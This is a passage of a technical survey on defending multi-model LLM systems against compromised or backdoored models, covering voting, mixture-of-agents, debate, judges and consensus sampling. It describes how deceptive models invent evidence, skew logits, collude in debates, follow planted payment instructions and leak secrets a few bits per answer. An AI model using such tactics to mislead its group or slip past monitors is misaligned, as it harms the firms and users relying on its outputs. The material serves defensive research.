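Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, had several models score each answer on five criteria and combined the scores with a geometric median, which extends the median to several numbers. The top-scoring answer was right on 71 of 100 questions, compared with 64 and 50 for two voting schemes. Those schemes were weak baselines, because the comparison assumed they would accept a middling answer proposed by a leader. In a test on one question with eight honest scorers, the system picked a correct answer when there were six hostile scorers but picked the attacker's when there were seven. The honest scorers were still in the majority, but their scores varied so much that the hostile ones could change the result.

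A server can count models' votes much more reliably than the models can reach agreement by themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups of Qwen models had to agree on one of the numbers their members had initially proposed, and none had a stake in which number was chosen. Even with no hostile member, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Merely warning the larger of the two models tested that hostile members might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

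### Answers that differ only in wording

If the combiner only counts answers as matching when their text is identical, an attacker who controls a minority of the models can win the vote. Suppose three sound models return "14 days", "two weeks" and "a fortnight" as the time a refund takes, while two compromised models return "90 days". The false answer wins because it gets two votes and each correct wording gets only one. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) calls this the Consistent Minority Effect and avoids it by using another model to interpret each answer before the vote.

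Sharma's system protects an assistant whose stored memories may include a false one planted by an attacker. It answers each question five times, each time reading a random five of 20 relevant memories. A single planted memory has a 1/4 chance of appearing in any given run and a 10.4% chance of appearing in a majority of the five runs. In tests, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with at least 93% without the defence.

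The judge sorted answers into correct, malicious and neither. Sorting answers this way is easier in a test built around a known false claim than in ordinary use, where the firm would have to determine whether two answers mean the same thing. A judge is also one more model that could be compromised or fooled. The firm can often avoid using a judge by asking every model for a number in a fixed unit or a choice from a list, and using ordinary code to reject anything else.

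### Comparing programs by running them

Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so the firm should compare what they do rather than their text. It can ask each model to write the login routine separately, run all five routines on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. The test inputs should come from an engineer or from several models, since a compromised model that chose them all could avoid the ones that expose the flaw in its routine.

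Picking one routine from the largest group is risky because a routine that also accepts the attacker's secret password would almost certainly agree with the others on every test input. The firm would then have a one in five chance of releasing it.

The firm would be safer keeping all five routines in use and letting them vote on every login, as in N-version programming. When the attacker types the secret password, one routine accepts it, four reject it and the login fails. This takes five times as much computing, which is trivial for a login check but may not be for a larger program. Voting on outputs can't stop a routine from doing something else while it runs, such as sending passwords to an outsider. To prevent that, the firm would have to run each routine with no network connection and no access to anything beyond the login it is checking.

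## Merging free-form answers when one contributor is hostile

Ordinary code can't count votes on an open question, such as how the firm should redesign its login system, because no two models will write the same answer. The firm has to merge the answers instead. In a vote, a losing answer has no effect on the result, but a merged answer may contain something from every contributor, including a hostile one.

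### Four ways to merge

A mixture of agents arranges models in layers. Each model in the first layer answers the question. Each model in the next layer reads the question and all the first layer's answers, then writes an improved answer. A final model reads the previous layer's answers and writes the one that the user sees. A 3-3-1 mixture has three models in each of the first two layers and one at the end. A hostile model in the first layer can mislead all three models in the second, while a hostile model in the second layer passes its answer straight to the final model. A hostile final model has full control over what the user sees.

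In a debate, several models answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote or another model then decides the final answer. A hostile model can argue for its answer in every round, and other models may repeat its claims.

The third method combines the models while they generate text. Before each token, every model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the combiner chooses a token using the average scores. One hostile model among six can control the choice, because logits have no upper or lower bound. Suppose the five sound models all score the right token 5 points above a harmful one. The hostile model can reverse the choice by scoring the harmful token more than 25 points above the right one. Averaging probabilities instead of logits would prevent this, since one model in six could then shift a token's probability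 by at most one sixth.

The fourth method merges the models' weights into a single model. One version, greedy soup, ranks the models by test score and adds them one at a time, keeping each only if the merged model's score improves. This keeps out a hostile model that scores badly, but it may let in a backdoored one that scores well on ordinary tests.

Averaging scores usually requires models that divide text into the same tokens, and merging weights requires models with the same architecture. A firm that rents its models as text-only services can use only layered drafting or debate.

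### One deceptive model among seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what one deceptive model could do to a 3-3-1 mixture. In the first test, the mixture answered 805 general questions from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo had written. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters won 38.1% of these comparisons by itself, after a correction for answer length. As the final model in an honest mixture, it won 49.2%. The researchers then told one second-layer model to argue against the other answers and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so the seven-model mixture did no better than the Llama model alone.

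One question was about what soil suits a cactus. The honest models recommended fast-draining mixes. The deceptive model called this a misconception and cited three invented papers in favour of clay and silt. The final model described this as an ongoing debate, told the user that recent research favoured clay, and suggested a compromise. Two of the three second-layer answers were right, so a vote on the soil type would have rejected the false one.

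The second test was harder because the final model had to answer multiple-choice questions about a story it couldn't see, using hints from the other models. The honest ones knew the right answer but were told not to state it. In the hardest version, each contributor saw only part of the story, and one second-layer model ignored the first layer and argued for a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%, not much better than the 37.9% that the final model scored with no help. Removing the deceptive model, along with its part of the story, raised accuracy to 89.4%, so the false argument did far more damage than the missing text.

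The position of the deceptive models also mattered. Wolf and colleagues made three of the six contributors deceptive in a version where every contributor saw the whole story. Accuracy was 23.2% when all three were in the first layer and 64.2% when all three were in the second, where they read the honest answers before writing their own. It fell to 9.0% when the deceptive models in the second layer ignored those answers. Reading honest answers can weaken a hostile model's argument, but an attacker can avoid this by building a model that ignores them.

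### What the final model can check

A larger final model helped in the reading test. When all the contributors had the whole story and one was deceptive, accuracy was 71.8% with a final model of 8 billion parameters, 87.8% with 70 billion and 91.8% with 405 billion. But with three deceptive contributors, even the largest scored only 43.0%. On AlpacaEval, one deceptive model lowered the score by 6.2 percentage points for the smallest final model and by 4.5 for each of the two larger ones.

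Size may matter less than whether the final model can work out the answer itself. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out that a model reading several candidate answers may pick one, combine several or solve the problem afresh, and that you can't tell which from its accuracy. In another of Wolf and colleagues' examples, the user had 12 eggs, dropped two and ate five. The deceptive model invented a mathematician and argued that 5.8 eggs were left, but the final model answered 5. It could do the subtraction itself, but it probably couldn't check three papers about cacti.

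Recent models have the same weakness when they can't see the evidence. In one experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), an attacking model argued with a worker model about a short fictional passage. The worker then reported its conclusion to a final model that had seen neither the passage nor the argument. The five final models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the wrong answer 95% to 98% of the time. When the final model also received the passage, it was right in all 780 trials, even though the workers were still wrong.

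That experiment had only one worker and no honest answer to compare with its output, so it doesn't measure the effect of one hostile contributor among several. It does suggest that a firm would gain more from showing the final model the original code or documents than from paying for a stronger final model.

Wang and Mannby also planted forged records in a set of files and had the coding agent Claude Code search them. With one set of forgeries, Opus 5 accepted the false claim on 1 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and on 75 when it delegated the reading to a weaker model, Haiku 4.5. The forged record lacked a reference number that every genuine record had. Opus detected this every time it read the files, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of the 180 trials. In a smaller test, the attack succeeded in 15 of 40 trials. A verifier that required the weaker model to quote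 the original record reduced this to 3, and one that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1.

### Discarding the odd answer out

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against a single deceptive model in the second layer. The table shows each defence's accuracy on the hardest reading test.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The final model reads all three second-layer answers | 44% |
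| Cluster and prompt | Sorts the three answers into two groups and tells the final model which answer is in which | 55% |
| Dropout and vote | Has the final model answer once for every possible selection of the three, then takes the most common result | 61% |
| Dropout and cluster | Does the same, but sorts the results into two groups and has the final model merge the larger one | 80% |
| Cluster and filter | Sorts the three answers into two groups and discards the smaller group before the final model reads them | 82% |

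The sorting uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm then splits the lists into two groups by similarity. On AlpacaEval, discarding the smaller group raised the win rate from 37.9% to 50.2%, slightly above the honest mixture's 49.2%.

Dropout and vote is easier to analyse. Three answers allow seven selections of one or more. If one answer is deceptive, three selections contain only honest answers, three contain a mixture, and one contains the deceptive answer alone. Suppose the final model is always right when it reads only honest answers and always wrong when it reads only the deceptive one. Suppose too that each mixed selection deceives it with probability p, independently of the others. The vote then fails only if all three mixed selections deceive it, so

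P(correct) = 1 − p³.

In the reading test, the deceptive answer won about half the time when no defence was used. At p = 0.5, the formula predicts 87.5% accuracy, far above the 61% that Wolf and colleagues observed. This is probably because an argument that deceives the final model in one selection will often deceive it in the others.

If two of the three answers are deceptive, the defence can reduce accuracy. Only one selection is then entirely honest, so the final model has to resist deception in all three mixed selections for the correct answer to win the vote. The chance of this is (1 − p)³, or 12.5% at p = 0.5, whereas a final model that read all three answers together would be right half the time.

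Clustering fails for the same reason. If two hostile answers make the same case, the filter discards the honest answer as an outlier. An attacker may need only one hostile model to create that majority, because a hostile model in the first layer could persuade two honest models in the second.

The filter also works only if the hostile answer looks different from the honest ones. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, the deceptive model argued for the opposite conclusion, so its answers should be fairly easy to separate. But a login routine with one altered line could look more like a sound routine than two sound routines look like each other. Dividing three answers into two groups always leaves one answer by itself, so the filter discards an answer even when every model is honest. If the hostile answer is no more likely than the others to be the odd one out, it survives two times in three, and then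 makes up half of what the final model reads instead of a third.

### One hostile model among six

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, compared eight ways of combining models. Their pool had five versions of a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a different field, and they added one hostile model. They made hostile models in four ways:

- a prompt that told the model to behave badly;
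- activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs;
- fine-tuning on wrong or unsafe answers;
- reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed, so that bad answers earned the most.

The eight systems were two routers, two systems in which models read one another's text, two that combined next-token scores and two that merged weights. The researchers ran them on ten datasets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. Cao and colleagues used hostile models from this study in their test of selectors.

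Performance fell most with the routers, although nobody attacked the routers themselves. When a router picks the hostile model, that model writes the whole answer. The worst of the four kinds of hostile model lowered average performance by 35.0% with one router and 21.7% with the other. The worst drop was 4.8% for debate and 7.1% for a system in which models commented on one another's drafts. One way of merging weights lost up to 8.1%, while greedy soup and plain averaging of next-token scores lost nothing on average. Simple averages of the ten published scores give somewhat different drops of 33% and 19% for the routers, 6% for debate and 7% for the commenting system. The gap between the routers and these two text systems is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.

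An average score across tasks can hide a serious loss on one of them. Even with plain averaging, the model trained on reversed rewards lowered the score on CocoNot, which tests whether a system declines requests it should not fulfil, from 49.9% to 45.4%. With another method of combining scores, which exaggerates the difference between the best and worst models in the pool, the same hostile model lowered the score on school maths from 56.5% to 22.0%.

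Yang and colleagues then added more hostile models to one router and to the debate system. With five hostile models in the pool, performance fell by 88% on CocoNot, 59% on school maths and 52% on a test of truthfulness. Hostile models that all behaved the same way did more damage than a varied group, much as colluding voters do more damage when they agree on one wrong answer.

Adding a hostile model raised some scores. In the debate system, adding a model with a hostile prompt raised the score on one instruction-following test from 43.8% to 61.4%. The hostile models started from the general version of Qwen, so they may have kept skills that the five specialists had lost. The comparison was also between five models and six, and an extra model can help even if it is hostile. In a pool of five models from several families, a hostile model lowered the school maths score in only five of eight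 tests. A hostile model may therefore do real harm even when the average loss is zero, because some ordinary benefit offsets it.

All four kinds of hostile model misbehaved on ordinary questions, so none of these averages indicates how well a method resists a backdoor.

### Outside judges

In the most successful defence that Yang and colleagues tested, an outside judge scored each model's first answer and excluded the lowest-scoring models before the rest worked together. The judge was either a general Qwen model or a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. The defences recovered 95.3% of the original performance on average. On CocoNot, recovery averaged about 89% and fell to about 75% in the worst case. With one router, for example, the steered model cut the CocoNot score from 61.3% to 16.8%, and the two judges restored it only to 48.4% and 49.2%. Defences without an outside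 judge, such as having the models vote to exclude suspicious members, did slightly worse overall.

These results probably overstate how well the judges work. The Qwen judge was the base model of every contestant in the main tests, so it may have shared their flaws and, as Goel and colleagues' results suggest, scored them too generously. One of the attackers was trained on reversed scores from a reward model in the same family as the one used as a judge, so that judge was almost certain to give it low scores.

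The judge also removed honest models that did poor work. In the system where models comment on drafts, the coding score was 64.3% with five honest models and no judge, and 87.9% with a hostile model and the Qwen judge. A fairer test would also give the honest pool a judge, then measure how much the hostile model still lowers the score.

A judge can exclude only what it recognises as bad, and a backdoored model's first answer may well look fine. The firm should have the judge score the answer to each important request, rather than judge a model once and trust it from then on. The judge should see the same source material as the contributors but come from a different developer. The firm also has to trust the judge, since a compromised judge could exclude every honest model.

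### Stronger models and subtler sabotage

Newer models can resist an openly hostile majority surprisingly well. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026), five models debated and a sixth wrote the final answer. Three of the five colluded on the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have failed almost every time. When GPT-4o played every role, the attack made the final answer wrong on 28.3% of the questions that the group had answered correctly without it. The rate was 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra.

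A final model that weighs evidence can therefore do better than a vote. In one case, three debaters with forged documents named the wrong winner of a Nobel Prize, but the final model rejected their sources as unreliable and chose the other two debaters' answer. The Astra figure appears to rest on two failures in 61 questions, so the true failure rate could be several times higher. The newer models also played the attackers, and they may have argued less forcefully for deliberately wrong answers.

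Hostile debaters can make the group's final answer wrong without persuading the honest ones. With GPT-4o in every role, at most 3.3% of the honest debaters who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. In one debate about the highest-grossing film, the two honest models first answered *Avatar*, then became unsure after the three hostile models insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. Neither honest model accepted the false answer, but the final model chose it because most of the group supported it.

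Debate was more dangerous when it could lead to actions. In another of *MADBench*'s tasks, the user asked only for an address change. A planted instruction led the models to read an unrelated bill, which contained a request for payment. Two of the five models recommended paying at first. After one round of debate all five did, and the final model sent the money. A model working alone read the same bill and didn't pay. The firm should therefore use ordinary code, rather than the group's agreement, to decide which actions a task permits. The final model is also a single point of failure. When the researchers gave it hostile instructions, the attack succeeded every time.

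The choice of honest models also matters. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested three-model debates on hard maths problems. Among the problems that every honest model first answered correctly, at least one honest model later changed to a wrong answer on 13.6% when all three were honest Llamas, and on 30.8% when one of the three Llamas was hostile. Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llamas with an honest model from another family, gpt-oss-120b, cut the figure to 6.1%. Some of the improvement may have come from gpt-oss-120b being better at maths rather than from its different background. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the three figures were 8.7%, 9.1% and 5.4%.

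The firm may not know whether a newcomer from another family is honest. When gpt-oss-120b joined two honest Llamas, the honest models finished with 71% accuracy if it was honest and 22% if it was hostile, compared with 42% for three honest Llamas. If the chance that the newcomer is hostile is q, adding it raises the expected accuracy when

71(1 − q) + 22q > 42,

which means that q must be below 59%. Nilayam and colleagues calculated a break-even point of about 98%, because they counted the share of changed answers that ended up wrong instead of final accuracy. Even 59% is reassuring about average performance. It is less so for a request that an attacker has chosen, where the firm would care more about the 22%.

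Limiting which models read each other's answers may help. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) trained a system to choose these connections. When one of three models turned hostile, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points with the trained connections and by 8.6 with ordinary debate. Those drops would equal two and six questions on a 70-question test, so the methods may differ by only four questions.

Most of these attackers followed a prompt and argued openly for a wrong answer, often one that the other models could check. Covert sabotage can do much more damage. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to mislead its group cut debate accuracy from 69% to 25%, although training the honest models on examples of the attack largely removed the effect. The firm may still get some warning. In *The Value of Variance* (2026), uncertainty within and between the models remained much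 higher when the final answer was wrong, even with a malicious debater present. The firm would lose that warning if an attacker could make the whole group confident in a wrong answer.

With current models, merging may also improve answers too little to justify the risk. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answer 100 research questions. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, organised the three answers to each question into notes, then wrote a merged answer from the notes. The merged answers scored 71.0, only 0.5 points above Opus 5 alone, which was within the margin of error. They met 51% of the marking criteria that only one of the three contributors had met. No contributor was hostile in this test, but a method that keeps about half of the good points made by only one model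 could also keep a false claim made by only one model. The saved notes would at least help an engineer trace such a claim to the model that made it.

For the login system, the firm could have its models debate the design in prose and let an engineer read the result. It should not have a final model combine code from all five, because one hostile fragment could compromise the whole routine. The separate routines described earlier, which vote on each login, keep one model's code from deciding the outcome.

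## Consensus sampling: answering only where models overlap

Voting fails on long answers because no two models write the same one, and merging answers lets a hostile model's text into the result. Consensus sampling avoids both problems. It takes a complete answer from one model, calculates how likely the other models were to write it, and returns it only if enough of them could have written it. Otherwise it tries another answer, and it abstains after a fixed number of failures. The models never read each other's answers, so a hostile model can't persuade the others.

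### What reading an answer can miss

Kalai and colleagues proposed consensus sampling partly because some of the planted flaws and hidden messages described earlier can't be found by reading the output. A model can hide a message in ordinary text by choosing among acceptable wordings. In a crude scheme, the seventeenth letters of successive sentences spell out the message. Paraphrasing often destroys a hidden message, but some messages survive it, and removing certain others would change the text's meaning.

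Comparing probabilities can expose such a message, as in the horse example. Suppose a compromised model hides a 67-bit secret in a picture, and only one in 2⁶⁷ of the pictures that a sound model would draw contains that secret. The compromised model has to choose from this fraction, so even if it otherwise imitates the sound model perfectly, it gives each of these pictures 2⁶⁷ times the probability that the sound model does.

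If two models independently produced exactly the same long answer, the firm would have good reason to trust it, even if one of the models was compromised. Exact matches almost never happen, so the firm can instead take an answer from one model and calculate how likely the other was to produce it.

### The algorithm and its guarantees

Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to the current request. The firm chooses s, the number of its n models that it assumes are safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round works as follows:

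1. Pick one of the n models at random, each with equal probability, and draw an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability of y under every model.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all n, and return y with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If y is not returned, start a new round. After R failed rounds, abstain.

If p₍₁₎(y) is the smallest of the n probabilities, p₍₂₎(y) the next smallest and so on, the chance of accepting y is

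[(1/s) Σᵢ≤ₛ p₍ᵢ₎(y)] / [(1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(y)].

This is never more than 1, because the average of the smallest values can't exceed the average of all of them. It equals 1 when every model gives y the same probability. It is close to 0 when y is likely under at most n − s models. If n − s models are compromised, any answer that no safe model would give falls into this last case, because only the compromised models can give it a high probability.

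The proofs are short. Call the top half of the fraction g(y). A round draws y with a probability equal to the bottom half, so it draws and returns y with probability g(y). Adding this up over every possible answer gives the chance that a round returns anything at all:

Z = Σ g(y).

The rounds are independent, so the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ.

Now let U be any set of unsafe answers. A round returns an unsafe answer with probability g(U), the sum of g(y) over U, and there are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R × g(U). For any answer, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any particular s models. This holds for the s safest models too, so g(U) is at most their average risk, and

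P(unsafe answer) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The firm doesn't have to define U or know which models are safe. If at least s of the n models are safe, the bound holds however the other n − s behave.

#### An example with three models

Suppose a request has two good answers, a and b, and one unsafe answer. Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 always gives the unsafe answer. The calculation below uses s = 2.

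| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 61% |
| b | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 61% |
| Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 3% |

Z is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.41. With R = 5, the method abstains 0.59⁵ = 7% of the time. Of the answers it returns, 0.01/0.41 = 2.4% are unsafe, so the overall unsafe rate is 2.3%. Returning the answer of a randomly chosen model would be unsafe 34% of the time. The guarantee allows an unsafe rate of up to 5 × 0.01 = 5%, but model 3 is already doing all the damage it can, since it gives no support to either good answer. If the firm knew that model 1 was safe, using it alone would reduce the risk to 1%.

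Raising R to 10 cuts abstention to 0.5% and leaves the unsafe rate at 2.4%. Choosing s is harder. With s = 3, the method accepts everything, so the unsafe rate is 34%. With s = 1, only the smallest probability counts, and model 3 gives both good answers a probability of zero. The method then abstains 95% of the time and every answer it returns is unsafe, for an overall unsafe rate of 4.9%. This happens even though Kalai and colleagues describe a smaller s as safer and it gives a bound that is at least as tight. The firm should therefore set s to the largest number of models that it is confident are safe, which is three if at most two of five models are compromised.

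Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method can match both the abstention rate and the worst-case multiplier on risk. The worst case covers every choice of which s models are safe and every possible unsafe set, so another method may do better in a particular case. In this example, if the acceptance rule used only the second-smallest probability, still divided by s, the unsafe rate would fall to 1.1% and abstention would be 7.5%.

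### Overlap and abstention

The overlap of a group of models is the probability they all share. For each possible answer, take the smallest probability that any of them gives it, then add these up:

Δ = Σ minᵢ pᵢ(y).

Overlap ranges from 0, for models that never give the same answer, to 1, for identical models. Models 1 and 2 in the example overlap by 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.81.

If more than half the models are safe, then Z is at least Δ/s, where Δ is the largest overlap among any n − s + 1 of the safe models. At most n − s models can give y a probability above the s-th smallest, so any group of n − s + 1 includes at least one that doesn't. The s-th smallest probability is therefore at least the group's minimum, and g(y) is at least 1/s of that minimum. In the example this gives Z ≥ 0.405, just below the true value of 0.41. If the two safe models overlapped by only 0.2, the probability of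 abstaining after R rounds would be at most 0.9ᴿ, and the firm would need 44 rounds to guarantee that it abstains less than 1% of the time.

Preparing for more compromised models makes abstention more likely. With five models, it is enough for two safe models to overlap well when s = 4, but three have to overlap on the same answers when s = 3.

#### The image experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on generated images. One of three sources hid a 67-bit secret in its images, and the other two were safe. Choosing a source at random produced an unsafe image 33% of the time, while consensus sampling produced none in 30. With a sample of only 30, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so the proof is better evidence of safety than this test.

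The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Z is therefore at least 1/2 whatever the third source does, and at R = 4 the method would abstain at most 6% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can reject a hidden message, but it doesn't measure how often different models would agree enough to answer. A firm that copied the set-up would also be relying on one model twice, so if that model had a backdoor, two of the three sources would have it.

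### A method first designed for copyright

Consensus sampling grew out of an attempt to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, then train a model on each half. The combined model gives every text a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. Suppose each model recites a different memorised text half the time and the two behave identically otherwise. Each memorised text has zero probability under the other model, so the combined model never produces either.

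In general, the combined model copies a work at most 1/Δ times as often as the model that never saw it. This is close to consensus sampling with n = 2 and s = 1, except that in the copyright setting nobody is hostile and the developer controls the training data, whereas consensus sampling allows some models to behave in any way.

Vyas and colleagues also tried a looser version on small photographs. They added copies of two photos to a training set until the copies made up about 2% of it. They then trained one model on the full set and one on each half, and rejected any image from the full model that it was more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to produce as either of the other two. This removed 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy. Such a high threshold can work because a model that has never seen a particular photo has a far smaller chance than 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰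 of reproducing it exactly, which they put at very roughly 1 in 2⁷⁶⁸⁰.

### Why long answers rarely overlap

The same paper shows why text is difficult. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of one web dataset, using the same recipe, and measured the overlap in their next-token predictions. The average loss was 0.228 bits per token for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for models with 125 million. A loss of k bits means an overlap of 2⁻ᵏ, so the typical overlaps were about 85% and 70%.

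Small losses like these add up quickly. If every token lost 0.228 bits, the overlap on a 100-token answer would be 2⁻²²·⁸, or about one in seven million. This estimate is too low, because a model that gives one word a lower probability than its partner does may give the next word a higher one, and the differences partly cancel. Kalai and colleagues add that a good model continues a convention already in the text, such as another model's punctuation style, even if it would have started with a different one. But the firm's models come from different developers and probably overlap less than two models that share a recipe. On a full login routine, consensus sampling would almost always abstain.

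The method is more promising for short or tightly specified answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications. The firm could try it on a one-line patch or a configuration setting.

For a yes or no answer, though, a majority vote is usually better. In the earlier example, one of five models always approves bad code and each of the others does so 10% of the time. With s = 4, consensus sampling gives approval a weight of 0.1 and rejection a weight of 0.675, so it approves bad code about 13% of the time. A majority vote approves it 5.2% of the time. The vote combines five judgements, so one model's mistake seldom decides the result. Consensus sampling returns a single model's answer after checking that others might have given it. Consensus sampling is most useful when answers vary too much to be counted as votes but are short enough that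 several models might give the same one.

#### Access to the probabilities

The firm needs the probability that each model gives to the other models' answers as well as its own, and few text-only services will return a probability for submitted text. If the firm runs only two of its five models itself, then n = 2. With s = 2, the method would accept every answer, and with s = 1, a compromised model could force it to abstain. To avoid both problems, the firm would have to run at least three models.

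The reported probabilities also have to be accurate. If a compromised model could report a falsely low probability for its own bad answer, it would bring the acceptance ratio close to 1. The firm can prevent this by asking only for next-token probabilities, checking that they add up to 1, and drawing each token itself, so that the reported probabilities are the ones that produce the answer.

The probability of an answer is also impractical to calculate for models that write out their reasoning first, because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to that answer. Vyas and colleagues had the same difficulty with their image generator, which can reach one picture by many paths, so they applied their test to the whole path instead. With a language model, this would mean comparing long passages of reasoning, which overlap even less between models than the answers do.

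### What a compromised model can still do

A compromised model keeps some influence even when consensus sampling works as intended. Kalai and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to a procedure in which the firm first draws R answers from its s safe models, and the other models can affect only which of these answers the firm returns, or whether it returns none.

Choosing the worst of several sound answers can still do damage. If sound models write an exploitable flaw into 40% of security-sensitive programs, as Pearce and colleagues found for an early version of Copilot, the chance that at least one of four programs has a flaw is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%. With R = 4, the guarantee therefore allows a flawed program up to 87% of the time. An attacker who needs the routine to accept a particular password of 12 random letters and digits has almost no chance, because a sound model would include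 that password in only about one in 3 × 10²¹ programs, and four attempts would only quadruple those odds.

The method is therefore best suited to harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident. In a November 2025 talk on the method, Adam Kalai gave jailbreaks as an example of a poor fit. If a jailbreak works on a safe model 5% of the time, multiplying that risk by ten leaves little protection. A backdoor is a better fit, because the attacker would have to plant the same one in more than n − s models.

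#### Leaking a secret a little at a time

The same argument limits how much a compromised model can leak. The model has R + 1 options for each request, including abstention, so each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits. At R = 4 this is 2.32 bits, so leaking the 67-bit secret from the image experiment would take at least 29 answers.

That protection is strong for one answer but weak for an agent that runs all day. A thousand answers could leak up to 2,322 bits, or about 290 bytes, which is enough for a password or an encryption key. The firm can limit this by capping how many answers a pool gives while it has access to the same secret, and by changing passwords and keys often. The risk of an unsafe answer also grows with use. At the 2.3% rate in the three-model example, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 100 requests is 90%.

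Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that such accumulation can defeat the related copyright guarantee. However small the limit on bits leaked per request, Cohen constructs a model that respects it and still lets a user recover the entire training set with more than 99% probability. The number of requests needed grows only polynomially with the size of the training set and the inverse of the limit.

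Cohen built this model for the proof, and a real one might leak much less. Cohen also reports that, in practice, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reliably made a protected image generator reproduce a chosen work, although the version they attacked differed from the original algorithm.

### A version that never abstains

Abstention protects the firm only if somebody can deal with the requests that go unanswered. Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, propose Reliable Consensus Sampling, first released in December 2025, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected answers. If all R rounds fail, it enters what they call the trace phase:

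1. Shortlist the answers with the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them.
2. For each, add up its n − s largest probabilities.
3. Return the answer with the highest total.

The aim is to defeat compromised models that give good answers very low probabilities so that the original method rejects those answers. This tactic no longer works in the last step, which ignores low probabilities. But the last step does use the n − s largest probabilities, and n − s compromised models can raise that many. In the three-model example, the unsafe answer has a total of 1 and the good answers 0.59 each, so the unsafe answer wins whenever it is on the shortlist. If repeated answers count separately, this raises the overall unsafe rate from 2.3% to 4.2%.

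Long answers make the problem worse. Suppose five models hardly overlap, one is compromised, and s = R = 4. Nearly every request then reaches the trace phase with all four rejected answers on the shortlist. A sound model gives any particular long text a minute probability, but a compromised model that always writes the same text gives it a probability of 1. Its text is chosen if the firm draws that model even once in four rounds, which has a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of happening, compared with 20% for a single random draw.

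#### The assumption about Z

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* bounds the risk by the original limit plus (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ, where ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns an unsafe answer. The proof treats (1 − Z)ᴿ as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow.

The term is roughly e^(−RZ), so it is small only if R is several times larger than 1/Z, not whenever Z is above zero. With Z at one in a million and R = 1,000, the term is 99.9%, and the risk is almost entirely ρ, which the proof does not limit. The paper's tests are also far from the assumed conditions. The original method abstained about 72% of the time even when fewer than half the models were compromised. Reliable Consensus Sampling starts with the same rounds, so it would have reached the trace phase about as often.

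#### Safe answers and unsafe ones

Cui and colleagues report that their method raised the average share of safe answers from 13% to 77%. They also report the share of abstentions, and the remaining responses are unsafe answers.

| Compromised models | Method | Safe | Abstained | Unsafe | Unsafe share of answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 28% |
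| Fewer than half | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% | 17% |
| Half | Original | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 42% |
| Half | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% | 19% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 91% |
| Colluding | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% | 32% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling gave unsafe answers about twice as often as the original method in the first and last settings (17% against 8%, and 32% against 16%). Much of its higher safe rate comes from answering requests on which the original abstained. If an engineer handles those requests, as one could for a login routine, the original is safer. If the firm instead resubmits each request until it gets an answer, the last column matters more, and the newer method does better there.

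These figures may not measure harm very well. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* counts an answer as safe if it came from a safe model, without checking the answer's content. Consensus sampling is supposed to accept a compromised model's answer when safe models might well have given it too, and such an answer may be harmless. The compromised models were also simulated by altering probabilities taken from three Qwen models. A better test would plant a specific flaw in real models and count how often it appeared in accepted answers.

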